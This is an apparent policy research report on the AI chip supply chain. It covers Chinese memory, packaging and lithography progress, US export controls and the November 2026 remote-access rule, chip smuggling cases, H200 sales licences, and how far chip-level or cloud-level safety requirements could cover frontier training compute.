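CXMT began trial production of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, in August 2026. In October, Reuters' sources said that just over 20% of the output was usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, or 21% overall. At that rate, CXMT has to start making almost five times as much memory as it can sell. It is going ahead anyway because China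 is so short of memory, according to Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026).

CXMT should start volume production of its HBM3E memory at the end of 2026. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Separate reports by Reuters and The Information make it fairly certain that CXMT has made HBM3E. The memory's quality is less certain, since HardverFokusz.hu puts its performance closer to HBM3, the previous generation.

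CXMT is more likely than SMIC to manage without EUV. Memory's regular, repeating structure is easier to print, and Micron made a comparable generation of DRAM entirely with DUV. But Morgan Stanley estimated in June that CXMT got only about a third as many bits from each wafer as its Western competitors.

CXMT is trying to make up for this with volume. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI show its HBM production rising from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

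### Packaging and stacked processors

China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent this work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Huawei hopes to use packaging to get around SMIC's manufacturing limits. Its LogicFolding technique stacks two layers of circuits, joined by direct copper connections, to fit more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area.

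Export controls don't cover most of the machines used for this method. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura showed a rival machine in March 2026.

Stacking makes low yields worse. If a factory joined whole wafers without first screening out bad dies, about half of the phone-sized stacks in Epoch AI's example would have two good layers, compared with fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Large processors also produce far more heat than phone chips. Huawei is therefore starting with phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend AI processor until 2030.

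### What is known about Chinese scanners

SMIC still depends on ASML's DUV machines, but China has started to make its own. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that production of immersion scanners had begun, with limited deployment. In *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, Li (2026) reported that Huawei finances important lithography suppliers and connects them with SMIC.

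These machines are not fully Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the main model contains Zeiss lenses of a kind that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its simpler dry scanners, which have no water film, have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories. This claim comes from *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, and is not independently confirmed there.

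Evidence of a Chinese EUV machine is thinner. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype contained parts salvaged from older scanners and could generate EUV light, but had not made working chips. All of this came from unnamed sources, who said that the government's target for working chips was 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic.

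Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His confirmation makes the programme's existence much more certain but gives little indication of how well the prototype works.

A start-up called Langdao Silex also exhibited an EUV light source that autumn, without switching it on. The company claims it produces more than 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, compared with the 200 watts or more that ASML needed in 2017. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao appears to measure the light before a mirror collects it. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese. Its staff told World Journal (*打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早*) that China can make the rest too, but less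 reliably than the foreign suppliers whose parts Langdao has trouble importing.

Langdao expects to need another three to five years to bring its light source to market. ASML's supplier took about six years to raise its light source's power from 11 watts in 2012 to 250 watts in commercial machines. China has the advantage of knowing the design works, but it also has to develop mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography to be ready until after 2030.

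### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That includes Nvidia chips they had bought legally, but not smuggled or rented ones. By then, Huawei had become their largest source.

The main forecasts compare Huawei's annual output with Nvidia's. In December 2025, McGuire made two of them in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

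| Forecast for Huawei | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips, under 3% of Nvidia's computing power | 1 million, about 2% | 2 million, 1% | – |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000, about 5% | 2 million, 4% | 4 million, 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million, under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | About 0.5% | – | About 1% |

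McGuire considered 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, at twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now treats it as the most likely figure. Analysts may therefore have badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could produce, partly because it had so many foreign components in stock. They still agree that Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

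Two banks sound more optimistic about China because they compare its chip supply with its own demand. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, up from 42% in 2025. Bernstein expects domestic production to exceed demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Either could be right even if Huawei remained far behind Nvidia, since demand in China is much smaller than in the rest of the world. But the two forecasts conflict, and Bernstein's is hard to reconcile with the present shortages.

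Epoch AI also tested a generous case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers expand very quickly. In that case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

With only a small share of the world's AI chips, Huawei's customers could not match the largest American training runs, but they could still exceed a fixed cap on the size of a run. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s in 2028, enough for more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

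### Models trained on Chinese chips

Running a model on Ascend chips is much easier than training one on them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's hardware, and Huawei supported it from the day of its release, but this doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used to train it. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained on Nvidia chips and used domestic ones mainly to run finished models.

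The best-documented large run on Ascend comes from Huawei itself. In April 2025 its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters that they trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1.35 × 10¹¹) × (1.32 × 10¹³) = about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This would put Pangu Ultra just above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, though well below the largest training runs of the time. Outsiders have only Huawei's account of the run. Huawei's Ascend chips may also have contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so even a successful run would not prove that a wholly Chinese supply chain can produce chips capable of the same training.

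DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which may soon provide a better test. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 36 days, or in 72 days at 20%.

### Do export controls preserve the chokepoints?

McGuire argues that the export controls are working, because SMIC cannot get the machines it needs for better processes and Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI agrees that the controls have reduced both the number and quality of Huawei's chips. On this view, the controls prolong China's dependence and give the United States and its allies more time to use that dependence.

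Critics reply that the controls fund the substitutes that will end this dependence. James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) points out that the controls give SMIC a captive market for AI chips. SMIC made 90.8% of its sales in China in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) argues that such profits finance research and better production lines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese customers have less reason to develop alternatives while they can buy ASML's machines, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*.

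Nvidia, which says China can already build competitive AI systems, would profit from looser controls, as would ASML. The critics' evidence is also mixed. CXMT went from a loss to a profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but a worldwide memory shortage would have raised its earnings even without controls. Observers quoted by Global Times say China will keep replacing foreign products with domestic ones whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, loosening the controls would not restore China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

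Three kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute:

- **Market shares for controlled and uncontrolled tools.** If controls drive substitution, Chinese toolmakers should gain faster where foreign machines are restricted. Naura's stacking machine counts slightly against this, since Chinese factories can still buy Besi's.
- **Ascend orders when Nvidia chips are available.** If Chinese developers switch to Nvidia and Huawei loses revenue, the controls have been creating its customers. Epoch AI says developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Beijing has sometimes blocked such purchases, however, so orders also reflect government policy.
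- **The performance of Chinese scanners without foreign parts.** A machine that printed critical layers at SMIC every day, using Chinese lenses, would be a real substitute. A prototype with salvaged parts is not.

So far, the evidence that controls have reduced China's output is stronger than the evidence that they have led China to develop equal substitutes. But controls could slow China this decade and still speed up its independence in the next. That would be a problem for a safety regime, because on the CNAS schedule described earlier, chips with built-in mechanisms would not be widespread before about 2033, and China might have its own EUV scanners by then.

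### Rare earths and other materials

China controls chokepoints of its own. It produces nearly all primary gallium and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals. Chipmaking machines need strong rare-earth magnets in the precision motors that move wafers, and a rare-earth compound, yttrium oxide, protects the inside of etching chambers.

Beijing has used this position to respond to American controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its HBM restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it required licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them, but it later eased these restrictions in the deal over chip-design software.

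In October 2025 China went further, with a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed licence applications case by case for material used to make advanced chips. China suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce.

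These controls would take time to stop chip production, because factories use small amounts of the materials and can stockpile them. They also encourage substitutes. In 2025 the US Department of Defense invested in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so until then Beijing could respond to a safety condition on Chinese buyers by withholding materials from ASML, TSMC or their suppliers.

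### What Beijing would have to agree to

A guarantee covering this chain would need support in Chinese law and inspectors with access to Chinese sites. SMIC and Huawei would have to declare their AI wafers, and CXMT would have to declare its memory. A count of HBM alone would miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's chips in 2026, so inspectors would also need to count finished accelerators at the packaging plants. Huawei controls the Ascend firmware, so it would have to add any mechanism that reports or limits use. Data centres such as the one in Inner Mongolia would have to let inspectors check what the chips were being used for.

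Outside estimates could not replace this access because they vary too widely. For 2025, they ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 Ascend chips. If all the chips were 910Cs, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates would equal about 470,000 H100s, enough for 15 forbidden runs.

China would probably expect the same access to American data centres. It might also ask for relief from export controls, such as permission for ASML to keep servicing SMIC's scanners. Granting that relief in return for production records would help a safety regime but weaken the policy of denying China chips, so Washington would have to decide which aim mattered more.

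Pressure on ASML or TSMC could not produce the same result. TSMC is already barred from making Huawei's AI chips, and ASML already sells China no EUV scanners, so neither has much left to withhold. ASML could stop servicing DUV machines, which would gradually reduce SMIC's output, but it cannot make Huawei change its firmware or open a Chinese data centre to inspectors. Once ASML's engineers had left, the United States and the Netherlands would also have less to offer Beijing in return for access.

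## Chips already sold, smuggled or rented

A safety requirement on new chips would not apply to the millions already running. Most of these are in data centres owned by five American companies, which could check how customers use them without new hardware. Smugglers have taken others to China, and Chinese companies rent more in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the United States began to regulate these rentals under a rule that also covers chips installed years ago.

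### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year and stood at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose that every chip made after that date had contained an agreed mechanism, and that nobody retired an old chip. The share of all computing power in use that the requirement covered would then be:

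coverage after t years = 1 − 1 ÷ 3.3ᵗ

| Years after the start | All chips in use (H100-equivalents) | With the mechanism | Without it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 0 | 20 million | 0% |
| 1 | 66 million | 46 million | 20 million | 70% |
| 2 | 218 million | 198 million | 20 million | 91% |
| 3 | 719 million | 699 million | 20 million | 97% |

The share of chips with the mechanism rises quickly, but the number without it stays the same. At 40% of peak speed, about 145,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, five times the total for the forbidden run in the earlier example. Even when 97% of all chips had the mechanism, the 20 million old chips could support almost 140 such runs at once.

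Starting later makes the problem much worse. On the CNAS schedule, the first chips with built-in mechanisms might ship in early 2029. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would by then have about 720 million H100-equivalents without those mechanisms. Growth may well slow before then, but even if computing power only doubled each year, there would be 160 million.

Failures and retirements would still leave many old chips in use for years. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, failures would remove only about 90,000 of the 20 million chips each year. Owners are more likely to retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If they retired a fifth of the remaining old chips every year, about 10 million would be left after three years, enough for 70 of the larger runs. Some owners would also sell their old chips, perhaps to buyers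 that regulators know much less about. A regime would therefore need to record resales and confirm that scrapped chips had been destroyed.

Better training methods would make old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If it continues, two years from now about 16,000 old H100s could match what 145,000 can do today.

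If a safety requirement applies only to the largest training runs at any given time, old chips matter less each year, because a developer using them would fall behind. If the requirement sets a fixed limit, old chips remain a problem for as long as they work.

### Who owns the existing chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their chips had the computing power of about 14 million H100s. The estimate omits some owners, so the five companies' true share would be lower if most of the missing chips belong to smaller companies.

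A cloud company controls who can use its chips, so it can impose conditions even on chips that have no built-in mechanism. It knows which customer is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. Renting 145,000 H100s for a 100-day run would cost about $700 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, an order no cloud company would overlook. The company could ask for the purpose of the run and the results of safety tests before providing the chips, and it could report the run to a regulator. It could also end the customer's access within minutes, whereas a refusal by TSMC would take about half a year to affect the supply of finished chips.

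A customer could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Each would see only part of the run, so a regulator would have to combine their records. Customer checks also do not work when the company that owns the chips is the developer, as with Google and Meta. Their reports on their own runs would need outside verification.

The remaining 29% comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 40 runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Neoclouds, AI developers, governments and Chinese companies own most of it.

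### Whom the remote-access rule covers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that in May 2025 BIS called the use of a cloud company's chips to train models for Chinese firms a warning sign, because the models might have military uses. But BIS had no clear rule against renting itself.

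The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a restricted customer. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted.

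The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A customer with 758 H100s would exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that a customer with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of them, would too.

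The rule depends on how much computing power a customer can use, not on the size of any training run. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 115 days to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold BIS set is therefore far below what frontier training needs. The rule also adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among its own sites.

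### What cloud companies must do

The duties apply to whoever has the chips, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that American companies run abroad have no exemption, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator has four main tasks:

1. **License existing business.** If it already supplies significant computing power to restricted customers, it must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).
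2. **Watch for changes.** BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as a new transfer of the chips. An operator that bought its GPUs in 2024 to serve Malaysian banks would need a licence before renting enough of them to a Chinese developer, even though the GPUs had not moved.
3. **Look behind the customer.** The operator has to check who owns or controls its customers. A permitted customer can also trigger the rule if it trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.
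4. **Share the results with chip sellers.** A seller must be able to show BIS how the data centre screens its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

The last duty gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, because sellers will hesitate to supply more chips to a data centre that keeps its customers secret.

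BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. These reports list the type, speed and quantity of the chips, the companies involved and any further end users, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

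Under the rule, foundries can also generally no longer accept a low transistor count as evidence that a Chinese designer's advanced chip isn't meant for AI. This probably explains why TSMC paused shipments to Chinese designers that month.

### Gaps and legal doubts

The restrictions on renting do not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, even if renting them in Johor would trigger it.

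A customer could also spread its work among unrelated operators. It would need 29,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which would take 42 operators providing 700 each. Training across so many sites would be slow and awkward, but a smaller run would need fewer operators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to separate restricted customers.

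BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside export law, because the seller doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access. That makes it harder to argue that BIS already had the power.

Yet BIS now claims that these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A court could reject those claims and still uphold the duties for the future.

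The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) commitment to the rule is also uncertain. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still have to decide on the licences.

### What is known about smuggling

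Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were as fast as an H100, 140,000 would be almost enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but 10,000 would not be enough even for the smaller forbidden run, which took 30,000 chips. Smugglers also sell to many buyers, so no single developer is likely to have most of the chips.

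Courts have confirmed only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the CNAS median estimate for 2024.

A much larger case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. This is the case with the dummy servers mentioned earlier. The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

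Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025.

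On 23 November 2026 the Department of Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Officials can list a company without a trial, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

Customer checks would do little about smuggled chips. A data centre that bought chips illegally has a strong reason to hide them, and its customers may not know where the chips came from. Location checks could expose some newer smuggled chips, but only if the owner could be made to connect them for the check.

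### From the H20 to the H200

While prosecutors pursued smugglers, the US government repeatedly changed its rules on which chips Nvidia could sell to China. After the controls of October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers. It had about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed but more memory, which made it useful for running models. The Trump administration restricted its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia ended the year with more than half a million unsold.

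In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed, in return for a 25% fee. A January 2026 rule had BIS review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

In November, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made licensing records public in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

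The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips. The Pentagon lists all four as having military links, though they may dispute the listing.

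An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as slightly more. The approvals therefore covered at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. That would be enough for six simultaneous training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations each.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by May, and a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

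### The AI Overwatch Act and the case for selling

The AI Overwatch Act would put limits on these sales into law. Senator Jim Banks added his version to the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In early December the Act was awaiting a vote in the same final package as the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

Eastland describes the ban as blocking sales of chips of Blackwell's calibre to China for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. If the limit is set at Blackwell's level, the Act might still allow sales of the H200, which is a generation older. Both mention provisions against remote access, which could give BIS the clear authority over rented chips that it may now lack.

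Supporters of sales fear that the restrictions will hurt American companies. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urges Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass the defence bill without the restrictions. Nvidia and its allies also argue that sales pay for American research and keep Chinese developers using American chips and software. Without these sales, they say, the developers would write software for Huawei's chips and help Huawei improve them.

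Opponents reply that the chips would strengthen China's AI developers and perhaps its armed forces. McGuire, the former official whose Huawei forecasts appear above, called it "astonishing" that so many of the approved chips were for companies with alleged military links. Another objection is that American buyers should come first. Banks proposed this priority in an earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, but Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep it out of the previous defence package.

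Huawei cannot meet the demand for its processors, so most H200s sold to China would add to the country's computing power. The claim that sales would displace Huawei's chips is therefore weak at present, but it could become stronger if Chinese production caught up with demand.

A separate safety argument for selling is that a government can attach safety conditions to a buyer's licence, but it has no such influence over someone using smuggled or Chinese-made chips. This helps only if the licences contain such conditions, the government is willing to stop sales when buyers break them, and Beijing lets its companies accept the terms.

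### Changing the test from nationality to training

These measures mostly depend on where a company is headquartered or where its chips are going. Under the remote-access rule, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese retailer that wants to train a customer-service chatbot. But an American developer can train a frontier model on 145,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence.

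Several parts could still be useful to a safety regime:

| Measure | What it depends on now | What a safety regime could use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | The customer's headquarters and available computing power | Duties that apply to installed chips and continue after the sale |
| Monthly reports for five countries | The destination and the recipient's American headquarters | Records of chip types, quantities and end users |
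| Licences for the H200 | The buyer, destination and intended use | Conditions that a buyer must accept before delivery |
| AI Overwatch Act | The destination and the chip's performance | Clear legal authority over rented computing power |

Remote access is the best place to start imposing safety requirements because cloud companies could apply them to the chips they already have. The companies would have to identify any customer, whatever its nationality, that might be carrying out a large training run. Runs should be measured in chip-hours as well as chips, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by using fewer chips for longer.

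A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 70 million H100-hours. A cluster at BIS's threshold would use about 6.6 million H100-hours in a year. If cloud companies reported every customer who used more than that in a year, a regulator could detect a large run even if the developer had divided it equally among ten cloud companies. These companies already record hours of use for billing, though they would have to convert hours on different chips to a common unit and protect their customers' secrets.

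The exemption for recommendation systems is the only part of the remote-access rule that depends on what the chips compute. Such a condition is hard to enforce because BIS relies on companies to describe the work truthfully, and a developer could label a training run as something else. A regulator could learn from customer records alone who had used 70 million H100-hours, but not whether the resulting model was safe. Under a safety rule, the cloud company could require the developer to provide signed records of the run and let an outside body test the model before the next stage of training.

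## Which companies and governments would have to take part

No supplier could provide a compute-level guarantee alone. ASML cannot tell an AI processor from other chips, and Nvidia does not control Google's TPUs. A safety regime would need more companies and governments to cover all frontier training than to cover most of it. Four American designers supply about 97% of the new AI computing power that analysts track, and the US government has authority over all four. Huawei supplies the rest, and only the Chinese government could bring Huawei into the regime.

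### The stages side by side

The table shows which of four tasks firms at each stage could perform: withholding products, counting and reporting output, building in a hardware-enabled mechanism, and continuing service only for customers that follow the rules.

| Stage | AI chips reached | Firms needed | Tasks | Delay before effect | Main substitute | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Nearly all new chips outside China | 1: ASML | Withhold, condition service | Years for new scanners, uncertain for servicing | DUV with multiple patterning | Netherlands, United States |
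| Fabrication | About 97% of new chips | 1: TSMC | Withhold, count | About 6 months | Samsung, Intel | Taiwan |
| Packaging | Most new chips | 1: TSMC | Withhold, count | About 2 months | Intel, Samsung, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly all new chips outside China | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Withhold, count | About 2 months after stocks run out | CXMT, designs without HBM | South Korea, United States |
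| Design | About 97% of new chips | 4: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | All four | Weeks for firmware, years for new hardware | Other companies' own designs | United States |
| Cloud | 71% of chips in use | 5 hyperscalers | Withhold, count, condition service | Minutes | Neoclouds, private data centres | United States, host countries |
| China's own chain | About 3% of new chips | 3: Huawei, SMIC, CXMT | All four | As for the stages above | Smuggled or rented foreign chips | China |

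The suppliers furthest from the data centre take longest to affect a developer. A ban on new lithography scanners would take years to affect one, while a cloud company could cut off a customer the same day. Among the American and allied suppliers, only the chip designers can perform all four tasks, so it makes sense to start with how much each designer adds.

### Coverage of new chips by designer

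Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists each designer's shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. Adding these up one designer at a time shows what share of new AI chips a requirement would cover.

| Designers taking part | Added by the last one | Running total | Coverage of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Nvidia and Google | 976,000 | 3,936,000 | 87% |
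| Those two and AMD | 226,000 | 4,162,000 | 92% |
| Those three and Amazon | 221,000 | 4,383,000 | 97% |
| Those four and Huawei | 132,000 | 4,515,000 | 100% |

The two smaller figures that can be checked agree with the estimates in Epoch AI's methodology. Epoch AI puts Huawei at 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, or about 132,500 a quarter. It also estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of the year. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, that is about 217,000 H100-equivalents a quarter.

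Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If Huawei had shipped 1.5 times as many chips as estimated, the four American designers' share of the total would fall only from 97% to 96%. Nvidia's share is less certain, and would fall from 66% to 59% if Google had shipped 1.5 times as many as estimated.

Outsiders can also make much larger mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but the next month Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The difference is equivalent in computing power to about 730,000 H100s, enough for five training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A regime would need the designers' own records and a way to check them.

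The sales data also leave out Meta's MTIA accelerators, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the processors of start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, though most are older versions much weaker than an H100. Epoch AI thinks the chips it doesn't track probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power in total. If 10% were also missing from the quarterly figures, the four designers would account for 87% of new chips instead of 97%.

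Some of the missing chips are Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites estimates from the market researcher IDC of 256,000 chips for Alibaba's T-Head and 116,000 each for Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. If all 488,000 were as fast as Cambricon's main chip, which Epoch AI rates at 0.26 of an H100, they would add about 127,000 H100-equivalents. Spread over a year, each quarter's share would be less than 1% of the quarterly total. All 127,000 together would still be enough for four of the smaller forbidden runs, which need 30,000 H100s each.

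### Why a foundry rule reaches new designers

A law that named Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon would not cover the next company to design an accelerator. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing one with Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects Broadcom to expand its work for other customers in 2026. Large developers already have a commercial reason to design their own chips, which may cost less than Nvidia's, and an exemption from safety rules would give them another reason.

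New chip designers still need a foundry, so a rule requiring TSMC to report every large AI die would cover OpenAI's first order as well as Nvidia's orders. TSMC already makes the Meta and Microsoft accelerators that the sales data omit. A few designs are made elsewhere. GlobalFoundries, for example, made Groq's first processor on an older process. If the rule also covered Samsung and Intel, few foundries outside it could make an advanced chip for a new designer. The foundries could also help enforce a law on designers by refusing to release accelerators that lacked the required mechanism.

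### What frontier developers use

A safety requirement matters most where developers train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American laboratories had in December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
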